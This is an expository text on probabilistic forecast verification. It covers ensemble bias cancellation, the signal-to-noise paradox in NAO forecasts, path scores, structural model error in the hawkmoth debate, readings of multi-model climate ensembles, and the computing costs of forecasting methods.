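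Here $\Delta\mu=\mu_x-\mu_y$ is the mean bias, $\Delta\sigma^2=\sigma_x^2-\sigma_y^2$ is the variance bias, and $\Delta\Sigma=\text{Cov}(X_i,X_j)-\text{Cov}(X_i,Y)$ is the covariance bias. With the factor $(n+1)/n$, the same result holds for any number of members. The difference is zero when the truth is exchangeable with the members, but it is also zero whenever the three biases cancel.

For instance, a mean bias of −0.3 cancels an excess variance of 0.09, but the combination is still detectable because the rank histogram slopes. A case with no mean bias is more troubling. Dirkson and Buehner simulated 100,000 forecasts of 50 members in which the members had a long-run variance of 4 and the truth had a variance of 1. The covariance was 3.3 between members and 1.8 between a member and the truth. The variance bias and twice the covariance bias are therefore both 3. The squared spread and the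 squared error are both about 0.7, and the rank histogram is flat.

In this Gaussian system, the rank depends only on how far the truth lies from the ensemble mean relative to the spread, and over all dates that distance has the right distribution. But its direction is wrong, because the truth is nearly always closer to the long-term mean than the ensemble mean is. When a very large ensemble has a mean of 2, the covariances imply that the truth averages 1.09, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The ensemble then gives a 66% probability to values above 1.64, although the actual chance is practically zero. Over all dates, the truth exceeds 1.64 on 5% of them, but the ensemble's average probability is 21%.

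A reliability diagram for that event clearly shows the overforecasting. A diagram for exceeding the median does not show a pure scaling error, because doubling every value leaves it on the same side of zero. In a companion simulation, the members' long-run variance was too small, at 0.6, and the spread and rank histogram again looked perfect. This time the truth tended to lie among the most extreme members, and the ensemble gave too little probability to extremes.

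Dirkson and Buehner also found that the reliability component of the CRPS, which resembles a rank histogram weighted by the distances between members, was close to zero in such cases. The full CRPS is more useful if the forecaster has another score to compare it with. By the Gaussian formula, the ensemble with a variance of 4 scores about 0.47, somewhat better than the 0.56 from always issuing the long-run distribution. A regression on past outcomes, such as EMOS, could reduce the score to about 0.08, which would show how much of the ensemble's information had gone unused.

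This kind of cancellation also occurs in an operational system. Dirkson and Buehner examined five-day temperature forecasts at the 925 hPa level, less than a kilometre above the sea, from Canada's 20-member global ensemble over two summer months. In the south-eastern United States the forecasts varied too much over the period, but the covariance bias offset this. After correction for the mean bias, the spread matched the error and the rank histogram was roughly flat, but the ensemble still predicted temperatures above the local 95th percentile too often. One region in one summer does not show how common the problem is, although biases of the same sign appeared in other regions and variables.

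### When tuning makes the ensemble worse

Weather centres often compare spread with error to decide how much to perturb their ensembles. Dirkson and Buehner warn that this can change the spread in the wrong direction. In their example, the members again have a long-run variance of 4 and the truth has a variance of 1, but the correlation is now 0.9 both between members and between a member and the truth. The squared spread is 0.4 and the squared error is 1.0, so a developer would normally conclude that the ensemble needs more spread.

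The table compares that response with the correct one for a very large ensemble. The first three numeric columns follow from the covariances, and the CRPS follows from the Gaussian formula.

| Ensemble | Members' long-run variance | Squared spread | Squared error of the mean | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.59 |
| With random noise added | 4.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
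| With every value halved | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 |

Adding noise makes the spread equal the error and flattens the rank histogram, but the members vary even more than before. The CRPS improves slightly, so a developer who checked only the change in score would see no reason to stop, even though the forecast is no better than always issuing the long-run distribution. Halving every value makes the members exchangeable with the truth, although it reduces the spread and, judging by the test, the spread should have increased.

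In the Gaussian systems that Dirkson and Buehner examined, an ensemble spread larger than the error always needed to be reduced. A spread smaller than the error could need to be either increased or reduced, unless the long-run variance was correct.

They propose replacing the comparison with three statistics for each place and lead time:

- the difference between the long-run means of the members and the truth
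- the difference between their long-run variances
- the difference $r-R$, where $r$ is the correlation between two members over many dates and $R$ is the correlation between a member and the truth

For the ensemble with a flat histogram and a variance of 4, these equal 0, 3 and −0.075. The covariance no longer masks the fault in the variance. When forecasters verify against observations, they must again subtract the observation error variance.

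The formula for spread and error does not require Gaussian data, but the flat histograms and the misleading CRPS component come from simulations in which the members and the truth were jointly Gaussian. Results could differ for other distributions. The three statistics are also a complete test only in the jointly Gaussian case. For rainfall, an ensemble could match all three and still have the wrong chance of a dry day. Nor can they show whether the spread changes correctly from day to day. The ensemble with its calm and volatile spreads reversed could pass all three, so grouping forecasts by spread is still necessary.

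### The signal-to-noise paradox

If the truth is exchangeable with the ensemble members, meaning that it behaves like one of them, the ensemble mean should correlate with the truth about as well as it does with a member left out of the average. In some seasonal forecasts it correlates better with the truth, so the model seems to predict the real atmosphere better than it predicts its own simulations. Weisheimer, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *The Signal-to-Noise Paradox in Climate Forecasts*, trace the first evidence for this in seasonal and longer forecasts to two studies from 2014.

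Researchers measure the effect with the ratio of predictable components, or RPC:

$$\text{RPC} = \frac{\text{correlation of the ensemble mean with the truth}}{\text{correlation of the ensemble mean with a member}}.$$

For a very large ensemble, the RPC equals $R/r$, so an RPC above 1 indicates the same fault as a negative $r-R$. A model can have this fault if all its members contain the right signal but at too low an amplitude. Averaging many members removes their noise and recovers the signal's timing, so the ensemble mean correlates well with reality. In any single member, the noise hides most of the weak signal.

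Most of the evidence concerns the North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO), a variation in the pressure difference between the Azores and Iceland that strongly influences European winters. In *Seasonal Predictions of the Winter North Atlantic Oscillation*, Comer, Scaife and colleagues (2026) combined several sets of Met Office forecasts into an ensemble of 132 members for each of 23 winters. The signal, which is the winter-to-winter variation of the ensemble mean with sampling noise removed, had a standard deviation of 2.5 hPa. The members varied around the ensemble mean with a standard deviation of 7.5 hPa. These figures imply a correlation of 0.31 between the ensemble mean and a member. The ensemble mean's correlation with the observed NAO was 0.44, or an estimated 0.46 for an infinitely large ensemble, which makes the RPC about 1.5.

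The evidence from only 23 winters is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the observed correlation runs from 0.06 to 0.74, and the paradox disappeared in 21% of resampled sets of winters. Comer and colleagues found a clearer result in the 11 winters with the strongest El Niño or La Niña, the warm and cool phases of the tropical Pacific. The correlation in those winters was 0.72, and the paradox appeared in over 99% of resamples. The forecasts had no skill in the 11 most neutral winters.

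### A real fault or a small sample?

Roberts and Vitart (2024), in *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts*, calculated how often chance alone would produce the paradox. If the true correlation is 0.2, a perfectly reliable ensemble of 100 members has a 30–35% chance of an RPC above 1.5 when tested on 30 dates, and about a 5% chance when tested on 300. They also found that resampling a short record gives confidence intervals for the RPC that are too narrow, particularly with fewer than 50 dates and a large ensemble. Comer and colleagues' resampling test used 11 winters and 132 members, so its nominal 1% significance probably overstates the evidence.

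Roberts and Vitart then tested ECMWF forecasts up to 46 days ahead. With 100 members and 80 start dates from 2001 to 2020, the winter NAO averaged over days 16–45 had an RPC of about 1.5, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 1.9. For daily values, some of the high RPCs came with combinations of spread, variance and correlation that would be impossible in an infinitely long record, which suggests that sampling error had distorted at least one of the three.

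A version with 10 members and 3,120 start dates from 1959 to 2023 had an RPC of about 1 at every lead time. Its grid was coarser, but resolution does not explain the difference, because the 100-member forecasts gave nearly the same results on both grids. The high ratio in the shorter record could be chance, or the atmosphere may have been more predictable in recent decades. Weisheimer and colleagues also report that, in seasonal forecasts covering 110 years, the paradox appeared towards the end of the twentieth century but not in its early and middle decades. A few winters contributed most of the effect.

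Roberts (2026) shows mathematically, in *Estimating ensemble-mean anomaly correlations and the ratio of predictable components*, that the original way of calculating the RPC gives values that are too low for small ensembles, because noise left in the ensemble mean is counted as signal. With the Met Office correlation of 0.31, a true ratio of 1.5 would appear as about 0.8 with ten members and 1.3 with 50. This error hides the paradox, so it cannot explain why early studies found it. Another common method gives values that are slightly too high, because it correlates the mean of all members with the truth but the mean of all but one with the excluded member. Using the same number of members in both correlations removes the bias.

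*A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (Bröcker and Bach, 2025) replaces the correlations with scores. It compares the score the forecast would get if outcomes came from the forecast distribution itself with the score it could reach on real outcomes after perfect recalibration. A better score on real outcomes indicates the paradox. On simulated data, this test and the RPC identified the same forecasts as abnormal, but on seasonal NAO forecasts the results from the different measures were unclear.

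### Competing explanations

If the fault is real, the model has either too weak a signal or too much noise. Comer and colleagues argue that the signal is too weak. Raising it from 2.5 to 3.9 hPa would remove the discrepancy and increase the total standard deviation from 7.9 to 8.5 hPa, which is compatible with observed winters. Reducing the noise instead would lower the total to 5.5 hPa, far less than the NAO varies. This argument is stronger than the estimate of the paradox itself, because reducing the noise could not be a complete remedy even if the exact ratio is uncertain.

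Several physical mechanisms could weaken the signal. Models underestimate how strongly the tropics influence the North Atlantic. Comer and colleagues consider this worth investigating because their forecasts had skill only when the tropical Pacific was active. *Missing eddy feedback may explain weak signal to noise ratios* suggests that travelling storms in models may also reinforce large-scale wind patterns too little. Kolstad (2026), in *Deficient ocean–atmosphere feedbacks constrain seasonal NAO prediction*, proposes that models poorly represent how November sea temperatures influence the following winter.

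Another explanation involves weather regimes, which are patterns that persist for days or weeks. If a model leaves each regime too easily, its members scatter too much even when it predicts the favoured regime correctly. *Development of the signal-to-noise paradox in subseasonal forecasting models* links the paradox to patterns that decay too fast, and finds the paradox only after the second week of the forecast. Comer and colleagues' calculation does not disprove this mechanism, but it removes the need for a mechanism that reduces noise while strengthening the signal.

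Neural forecasts have a similar problem. *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model* (2025) reports that two versions of GenCast predicted the NAO over 20 years with correlations of 0.37 and 0.42, compared with 0.25 for ECMWF's physical model, but that their predictions varied too little from year to year. GenCast has no hand-written formulas for clouds or turbulence, so errors in such formulas are unlikely to be the whole explanation. It could have lost slow signals because it learned from steps of only 12 hours.

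Weisheimer and colleagues describe a workshop of nearly 40 specialists who did not agree on the cause of the paradox and thought a single model deficiency was unlikely to explain it. Users who believe in the paradox should amplify the ensemble mean, by a factor of about 1.6 in the Met Office case, but if the high ratio came from chance, amplification would make the forecasts overconfident. Roberts and Vitart therefore recommend testing such corrections on forecasts made after the factor is set.

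### Testing whole paths

An ensemble can pass every test so far at each time step and still combine the steps wrongly. The energy score from the first section has the formula

$$\text{ES}(F,y)=\mathbb E\lVert X-y\rVert-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\lVert X-X'\rVert.$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent paths from the forecast $F$, $y$ is the observed path, and the double bars denote the ordinary distance between vectors. The variogram score instead compares differences between pairs of steps:

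$$\text{VS}_p(F,y)=\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\left(|y_i-y_j|^p-\mathbb E|X_i-X_j|^p\right)^2.$$

The user chooses the power $p$ and the weights $w_{ij}$, which can emphasise neighbouring steps.

Each score misses something that the other detects. Suppose the true values on two days are Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. These are the expected scores with $p=1$ and a weight of 1:

| Forecast | Energy score | Variogram score |
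|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| Correct for each day, but no correlation | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Correct correlation, but both means too high by 1 | 1.22 | 0.15 |

Leaving out the correlation worsens the energy score by only 3%, which a forecaster could easily mistake for chance variation, but it more than triples the variogram score. However, the variogram score does not change when both means are too high by the same amount, because the difference between the two days stays the same. Choi and colleagues' tests on real series showed a similar contrast.

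Errors can also cancel in the variogram score. If a forecast has a variance of 2 on each day and a correlation of 0.9 between the days, the difference between the days has a variance of $2\times2\times(1-0.9)=0.4$. The true variance of the difference is also $2\times1\times(1-0.8)=0.4$, so the forecast gets the same variogram score as the correct one, although its distribution for each day is too wide. The CRPS for the separate days would reveal the excess width.

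When a decision depends on one feature of the path, forecasters can test that feature directly. The shop that restocks weekly could add up the days in each simulated path and draw a rank histogram of the totals. In the earlier example, the shop treated days with a correlation of 0.5 as independent, so actual weekly demand would fall outside the 95% interval about 33% of the time. This error would be visible within a few months of sales.

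## Model error and the meaning of a true forecast distribution

When a model's equations are exactly right, an ensemble should match the distribution obtained by carrying forward, through those equations, the uncertainty about the present state that remains after all the measurements. If 30% of the members of such an ensemble have rain, and the ensemble is very large, a 30% chance of rain is the best forecast anyone could make from those measurements. Interpreting an ensemble this way relies on the perfect-model assumption.

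No model of the weather, the climate or an economy satisfies this assumption. When the equations are wrong, the same procedure computes the uncertainty about the future of a system slightly different from the real one.

### A pond with a slightly wrong equation

Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, use a thought experiment to argue that even a tiny error in a model's equation can ruin a probabilistic forecast. A demon knows exactly how many fish are in a pond and the equation for how the population changes. His senior apprentice knows the equation but has imprecise measurements of the population. His freshman apprentice has the same measurements and a slightly wrong equation. Both apprentices start from the same, correct distribution for the present population.

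Let $x$ be the population as a share of the most fish the pond can hold. The freshman's equation for the next week is $4x(1-x)$, the chaotic equation from the section on physical simulations. The true one is

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\varepsilon)\,4x_t(1-x_t) + \varepsilon\,\tfrac{16}{5}\,x_t\left(1-2x_t^2+x_t^3\right), \qquad \varepsilon = 0.1.$$

The two equations never differ by more than 0.005 in a single week. The table follows both from a starting value of exactly 0.400.

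| Week | Freshman's equation | True equation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.520 | 0.516 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| 8 | 0.358 | 0.216 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.298 | 0.877 | 0.58 |

If the apprentices know the starting value only to within a standard deviation of 0.0001, the senior apprentice's 95% interval after eight weeks runs from 0.18 to 0.26 and covers 95% of outcomes. The freshman's interval runs from 0.31 to 0.41 and covers almost none.

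Frigg and colleagues ran 1,024 members through both equations and sorted the results into 32 equal bins. The two distributions overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks but were almost completely separate after eight. They then repeated the experiment from 2,048 random starting points and measured the distance between the distributions by relative entropy, which is zero for identical distributions and could reach about 10.4 here. The freshman's eight-week forecast agreed with the senior apprentice's in about a quarter of cases, and the distance was 7 or more in almost half.

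Their general argument has five steps:

1. With the right equations and the right starting distribution, an ensemble gives probabilities that people can act on.
2. The models that scientists use for complex systems have structural error, meaning that the form of their equations is wrong.
3. In a nonlinear model, a small structural error can make the probabilities badly misleading.
4. Forecasters should expect this problem in nonlinear models generally, unless they have a specific reason to think that their model is immune.
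5. Averaging over many models does not remove it.

They conclude that forecasters should not treat a nonlinear model's output as probabilities for betting, insurance or policy without an argument that the particular model can support such probabilities.

### How much the starting uncertainty matters

The first two steps are hardly in dispute. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, calls it uncontroversial that climate models contain structural error. The pond example also establishes the third step, since a single example proves that something can happen. Even *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), which criticises the argument, accepts that in some cases model error seems to destroy forecast skill faster than ordinary chaos does.

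The quality of the freshman's forecast depends on how precisely he knows the starting value. If its standard deviation is 0.0001, the error in his equation puts his ensemble mean almost ten standard deviations off after one week. If it is 0.001, about two-thirds of outcomes after eight weeks lie between 0.05 and 0.45, while two-thirds of his ensemble members lie between 0.14 and 0.62, so his forecast is biased but no longer absurd. Structural error is most dangerous when a forecaster knows the present state much more precisely than the equations.

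Frigg and colleagues argue that forecasters can deal with an uncertain starting state by using a distribution, but have no comparable remedy for structural error. Random changes to the model, like those in ECMWF's physics scheme, are a partial remedy. If the freshman added random noise of about 0.003 every week, his ensemble would widen enough to include the outcome. But after eight weeks it would also cover most of the possible range, losing nearly all the sharpness that the senior apprentice's forecast still has. He would also need a way to find out how large the noise should be.

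### From one pond to all nonlinear models

The fourth step depends on structural stability. A system is structurally stable if every sufficiently small change to its equations produces a topologically equivalent system, meaning that a continuous and reversible deformation turns the old paths into the new ones. In 1966 Stephen Smale proved that in higher dimensions, some systems have no structurally stable system near them. Frigg and colleagues infer that a modeller should assume instability until someone shows otherwise. They acknowledge that they have a plausibility argument but no rigorous proof for the last link, from structural instability to diverging probabilities.

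Thompson and Smith, in *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect*, describe a supposed general phenomenon in which a model's equations can be arbitrarily close to the correct ones without its solutions being close to the correct solutions. The name is modelled on the butterfly effect, the sensitivity of chaotic systems to their starting state. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An antidote for hawkmoths*, reject the comparison. The usual definition of the butterfly effect requires almost all nearby starting states to diverge exponentially fast, whereas a lack of structural stability implies nothing about how large the divergence is or how fast it grows. There is also no natural way to measure the distance between two equations, or to say what share of all possible equations has a given property.

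A small example supports this objection. In the equation $y_{t+1}=y_t$, every path stays where it starts. Multiplying the right-hand side by 0.999999 makes every path shrink towards zero. The original system is therefore structurally unstable, yet after 1,000 steps the two forecasts differ by only 0.1%.

A small error in the equation can also ruin forecasts of a structurally stable system. Take a point on a circle of circumference 1 and double its position at every step, dropping whole turns. This system is structurally stable. If the true equation also adds 0.001 at each step, its paths are the old ones shifted by 0.001. But forecasts made with the two equations from the same starting point are 0.255 apart after eight steps, about a quarter of the way round the circle. Even the two fish equations are topologically equivalent, by a standard theorem about curves with a single hump. The freshman's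 forecast fails because ordinary chaos amplifies the error in his equation, and this would happen even if the system were proved structurally stable.

Smale's theorem is also weaker than the fourth step requires. Lam points out that it leaves open whether particular classes of climate models are stable, and that the claim "most systems are unstable" would need a measure on the space of systems, which nobody has. Lam still defends a more modest concern, that a model whose paths have a different overall pattern from reality may mislead a decision-maker even if no one can calculate how fast the error grows. Proving structural stability for every model seems hopeless to Lam, who suggests checking instead that the specific results people rely on survive plausible changes to the model. *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos* (2022) also argues that chaos-like sensitivity to equations is neither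 necessary nor sufficient for small model errors to produce wrong results.

Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that these criticisms fail and restate their claim that structural error limits what a structurally unstable model can forecast. That conditional claim could be true of many models, but users can't tell from it how soon a model reaches the limit, which is what they need to know. The general version of the fourth step also remains unproven.

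### Does the argument reach climate projections?

Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, treat the pond as an argument by analogy and think most of the claims built on it are overstated. One of their objections, as Nabergall and colleagues summarise it, is that climate projections do not depend on the starting state. The projections describe how long-run averages respond to changes in greenhouse gases and other influences, whereas the freshman was trying to predict the population in a particular week.

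The pond example offers some support for this reply. After 16 and 32 weeks, the apprentices' distributions looked similar again because both had spread out towards the long-run distribution. Frigg and colleagues respond that similar equations need not have similar long-run distributions, and that a changing climate has no fixed long-run distribution to approach.

The first part of their response is correct. If the 4 in the freshman's equation is changed to 3.82, the population wanders irregularly between about 0.16 and 0.96. If it is changed to 3.83, the population settles into a cycle of three values: 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96. Over one week, these two equations differ by at most 0.0025, half the error in the pond. So moving from weather to climate removes the particular failure that the pond demonstrates, but a small model error can still greatly change the long-run behaviour.

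The two sides also disagree about how much the argument would undermine. Frigg and colleagues mainly target detailed projections such as UKCP09, a British project that offered forecasts for the hottest day in central London in 2080. They say the argument does not threaten the conclusion that humans are causing warming, which basic physics and observations support. Nabergall and colleagues reply that the argument does not distinguish detailed projections from basic ones, and that scientists need models to attribute warming to human activity, since nobody can observe a world without it. This unwelcome consequence does not refute the argument, but it does show that the argument needs a way to tell which quantities it undermines. Lam's proposal to test each result against changes in the model would provide one.

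### What the range of a multi-model ensemble means

Climate scientists already do something like this by comparing models from different centres. The main collection is the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which centres run their own models under the same assumptions about future emissions. Lam cites Hawkins and Sutton (2009), who found that differences between models tend to outweigh natural variability in decade-average temperatures at longer lead times. A single model's ensemble would therefore leave out much of the uncertainty.

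A multi-model ensemble is still not a random sample of possible models. Each centre tries to build the best model it can, using the same textbooks and observations and often the same code. Several European models, for instance, share the ocean component NEMO.

Shared errors make the models' range too narrow, as they do for neural networks trained on the same record. If the truth were exchangeable with 30 models, it would fall outside their range in 2 cases out of 31, or 6.5%. If the models also share a Gaussian error with the same standard deviation as the differences among them, this rises to 17%, and the increase cannot be detected from the ensemble alone.

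One interpretation treats the models' results as a probability distribution, so if 24 of 30 models project more than 2 °C of regional warming, the chance of that much warming is 80%. The philosopher Wendy Parker has objected that nobody designed these ensembles to sample the uncertainty. The percentage also depends on which models the centres submit. If 18 of 30 models exceed a threshold and one centre then submits ten variants of a model that exceeds it, the share rises from 60% to 70% without any new evidence about the climate.

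Frigg and colleagues' fifth step generalizes this criticism. Averaging properly would require a probability for every possible model, but the class of all models has no clear boundary, no natural measure, and perhaps no attainable perfect member. These are serious obstacles to an objective average, though less serious for someone who accepts that the weights are a prior, chosen by judgment and open to challenge like any other.

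In 2007, David Stainforth, Leonard Smith and their co-authors proposed a more cautious reading, treating the range as a lower bound on the uncertainty. Another reasonable model could widen the range but never narrow it, so planners should not dismiss any outcome inside it, and outcomes outside it are also possible. The weak point is deciding which models are reasonable. In 2005, the climateprediction.net project varied the parameters of a single model and obtained long-run warming from doubled carbon dioxide ranging from less than 2 °C to more than 11 °C. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) combined several kinds of evidence and gave a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. Evidence from outside an ensemble can therefore justify a much narrower range than the ensemble's.

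The philosopher Gregor Betz holds that a simulation can at most show that an outcome is possible, meaning compatible with what scientists know. It may not show even this, because climate models contain simplifications that their developers know to be false, and the outcome may depend on one of them.

The readings give different answers about the same 30 models:

| Reading | 24 models exceed 2 °C | An outcome outside the range of all 30 |
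|---|---|---|
| Probability distribution | The chance is about 80% | Very unlikely |
| Lower bound on uncertainty | Warming above 2 °C needs planning for, with no stated chance | Cannot be ruled out |
| Set of possibilities | Warming above 2 °C is possible if the simulations fit what is known | Open until evidence excludes it |

The IPCC's 2013 report used the spread of CMIP models as a "simple, but crude, measure of uncertainty" (quoted in Science of Doom's *Natural Variability and Chaos*, 2014). The spread is defensible for a rough comparison of regions or decades. It is much less reliable for estimating the height of a flood with a 1% chance, because shared errors and the choice of models affect the tail most.

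### Probability as a state of information

Even with a perfect model, "the true distribution" means the distribution given a particular set of measurements. The argument so far has assumed that there is only one such distribution for a forecast to match. In the pond, the demon gives one value a probability of 100%, while the senior apprentice spreads the probability over many. Their distributions differ because they know different things, and neither is wrong. Similarly, the ideal and climatological forecasters of Gneiting and colleagues issued different distributions for the same day, and both were calibrated.

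In the 1980s, the statistician Philip Dawid developed the view that a forecast probability expresses a state of information and is judged against outcomes. On this view, the freshman needs calibrated probabilities that are as sharp as his information allows, but they do not have to match the senior apprentice's distribution.

In Frigg and colleagues' casino example, the freshman takes bets on which of the 32 bins the population will be in four weeks later, at odds set by his model. If he gives a bin a 10% probability, he pays ten times the stake. Nine gamblers start with £1,000 each. Each always bets a tenth of their money, and only on bins whose stated probability is in a certain range, such as 1/16 to 1/8. They have no information that the freshman lacks. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine had at least ten times their starting money. In repeated runs from 2,048 starting distributions,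 a casino with £1 million usually went bankrupt within a few rounds, and none lasted longer than 40.

These forecasts had looked nearly right, so small errors in probabilities can be expensive. Frigg and colleagues suggest shortening the odds by never using a probability below some minimum. With a minimum of 5%, two gamblers still won, and with 20% none did. But a minimum of 20% for each of 32 bins adds up to at least 640%, so the casino survives by underpaying, and its odds no longer carry much information about the fish.

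A better option for the freshman is to correct his probabilities, since he sees the outcome of every bet. A gambler who bets only on events in one band of probabilities can win steadily only if those events happen more often than the freshman states. If his 10% events happen 15% of the time, each pound staked on them returns £1.50 on average. After a few hundred rounds he could notice this and change 10% to 15%. Correcting every band this way would remove the advantage of the gamblers' strategies, but the freshman's equation would be as wrong as before, so someone who knew the true equation could still beat him.

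He might even discover the missing term. His forecast is most misleading when he knows the population far more precisely than 0.005, and if single measurements are that precise, a plot of his one-week errors against the population would show the difference between the two equations. In the thought experiment, he has an excellent starting distribution but no record of past forecasts, an unusual combination in practice.

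Calibration has to be checked against real outcomes. Dawid proved in 1982 that a Bayesian who updates on each outcome must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. The theorem holds under the forecaster's own probabilities, so it applies equally to a Bayesian with a bad model, and this certainty is not evidence that the model's assumptions are correct.

### Forecasts with and without a record

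Five-day temperature forecasts can be checked against thousands of past cases. With 10,000 independent forecasts, the measured coverage of 90% intervals has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so forecasters can detect and correct quite small errors without knowing which equation is responsible. For these forecasts, Frigg and colleagues' warning is a good reason not to use raw model output, but it is not a reason to doubt probabilities that have passed demanding tests. Those tests can still miss errors, particularly errors that cancel or that affect rare events, and past results become less informative whenever the system changes.

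Coverage is harder to verify for seasonal forecasts. With 23 winters, the standard error of the coverage is 6.3 percentage points, so a nominal 90% interval that covers only 80% of outcomes could easily pass a coverage test.

There is no record for the temperature in 2100, and checking 20 successive 80-year forecasts would take 1,600 years. Scientists can test the models on past climate, but developers knew much of that climate when they built and tuned the models. Another test treats one model as the truth and checks whether a forecast made from the others covers that model's result. This shows whether a method handles the differences between models, but it cannot detect an error that all of them share.

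Under Dawid's view, a probability for 2100 is still meaningful as a summary of what someone knows and assumes, although it lacks the support that verification gives a weather forecast. If the probability changes a lot under other defensible assumptions, the lower-bound and possibility readings are weaker claims and easier to defend. They also make a planner's decision harder, because the planner can't minimise expected cost without probabilities. The usual alternative is to look for a plan that performs acceptably across the whole range.

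## Computing cost and accuracy side by side

Probabilistic forecasting requires computation at two stages. Forecasters fit a model once, or at every retraining, and run it each time they need new probabilities. A method can require little computation at one stage and a lot at the other, so the total computation depends on how many forecasts forecasters make between fits.

| Method | Cost of fitting | Cost of each forecast | What multiplies the cost | What can run in parallel |
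|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula (ARIMA, exponential smoothing) | A few parameters for each series | Almost nothing | Number of series | Series |
| Network that outputs parameters or quantiles for the whole horizon | One training | One network run | Size of the network | Series and time steps |
| Simulated paths | Fitting the model that generates them | One model run per path and step | Paths × steps, and × denoising passes for diffusion | Paths, but not steps |
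| Markov chain Monte Carlo | Thousands of passes through the record | Paths from the stored draws | Length of the chain and of the record | Separate chains, but not steps within one |
| Separately trained networks | One training per network | One forecast per network | Number of networks | Networks |
| Physical ensemble | Years of model development | Data assimilation and one simulation per member | Members, and about 8 for each halving of the grid spacing | Members and regions, but not time steps |
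| Correction from past errors | Forecasts for many past dates | Almost nothing | How often the forecaster refits it | Locations and lead times |

The formulas in the first row are quick to compute only after someone has estimated the parameters. *Multi-Objective Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (Borchert, Salinas and colleagues, 2022) reports timings for 13 methods on 44 datasets. The ARIMA software estimates its parameters when it makes the forecast, and on average it took about 31,000 times as long as repeating last season's value. DeepAR took 22 times as long as that baseline, not counting its training. For a company with a million series, the classical method, ARIMA, can therefore be slower than DeepAR.

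### An experiment with 17 models

Besher and colleagues compared 17 models on three datasets: monthly airline passenger numbers, with 12 months to forecast; hourly road occupancy at 963 sensors around San Francisco, with 24 hours to forecast; and daily COVID-19 cases in 11 Belgian provinces, with 30 days to forecast. They kept each software library's default settings, took 100 draws from every model and ran everything on one NVIDIA T4 graphics processor (GPU). They fitted each model once per dataset, with one random seed, and forecast only the final stretch of the data.

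These are some of the results for traffic:

| Model | Training, seconds | Forecasting, seconds | Coverage of 95% intervals | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with quantile outputs | 170 | 0.34 | 93% | 0.0077 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 16 | 0.09 | 91% | 0.0085 |
| Residual bootstrap | 89 | 0.08 | 95% | 0.0088 |
| TimeGrad (diffusion) | 285 | 16.3 | 95% | 0.0090 |
| Chronos-2 (foundation model) | 5, for loading | 661 | 99% | 0.0109 |
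| DeepAR | 121 | 0.20 | 97% | 0.0157 |
| Normalizing flow | 391 | 26.8 | 80% | 0.0250 |

Chronos-2 needed no training on the traffic data, but a single forecast took 661 seconds, more than twice as long as training TimeGrad and running it once. Some of that time may come from the software. Chronos-2 outputs all its quantiles directly, so it doesn't need 100 draws, and Besher and colleagues note that inference times for foundation models depend on the workload and the implementation.

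On the Belgian data, which has only 11 series, Chronos-2 took 12 seconds per forecast, while DeepAR took 32 seconds to train and about a tenth of a second per forecast. DeepAR therefore takes less total time from the third forecast onwards, unless the user retrains it before every forecast, in which case Chronos-2 remains faster.

### Why more computing did not give better calibration

The Belgian results show how little cost had to do with calibration:

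| Model | Training, seconds | Forecasting, seconds | Coverage of 95% intervals | Winkler score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 4 | 0.07 | 27% | 3,718 | 134 |
| TimeGrad | 233 | 16.5 | 56% | 762 | 55 |
| DeepAR | 32 | 0.12 | 82% | 489 | 48 |
| Residual bootstrap | 49 | 0.09 | 98% | 693 | 67 |
| Chronos-2 | 1, for loading | 11.9 | 98% | 447 | 44 |
| Gaussian process | 91 | 12.0 | 100% | 7,381 | 499 |

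Extra computing mostly allows a more flexible distribution or more draws. Coverage depends on whether the width of the intervals matches the errors on new data, and more computing doesn't guarantee that match. TimeGrad can represent a distribution of almost any shape, but the shape was learned from earlier phases of the epidemic. The number of draws explains little of its low coverage, since intervals from 100 draws would still cover about 93% of outcomes if the distribution were right.

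Monte Carlo dropout needed little computation, but its prediction intervals were far too narrow because nothing ties their width to the size of the forecast errors. Such narrow intervals suggest that the software adds no random noise to the outputs. If so, the intervals also leave out the day-to-day variation in cases.

The Gaussian process failed in the opposite way, by producing intervals that were too wide. It treats all values as jointly Gaussian, with correlations that depend on how far apart they are in space and time. Its intervals contained every observed value, so its Winkler score equals their average width, 7,381 cases. Its point forecasts were off by only 119 cases on average, so issuing them alone would have given a CRPS of 119 instead of 499.

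DeepAR had a better CRPS than the residual bootstrap despite its lower coverage, because its forecasts were closer to the outcomes (an average error of 65 cases against 97). Besher and colleagues call the residual bootstrap a bootstrap ensemble, but its point errors are identical to those of the same network with fixed-width intervals on all three datasets. It therefore probably adds resampled errors to one network's forecast, which would also explain why it needs so little computation.

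Conformal prediction's intervals covered 100% of the Belgian outcomes and were 2,741 cases wide on average. The method used errors from the 90 days before the forecast, which were evidently a poor predictor of errors over the next 30 days.

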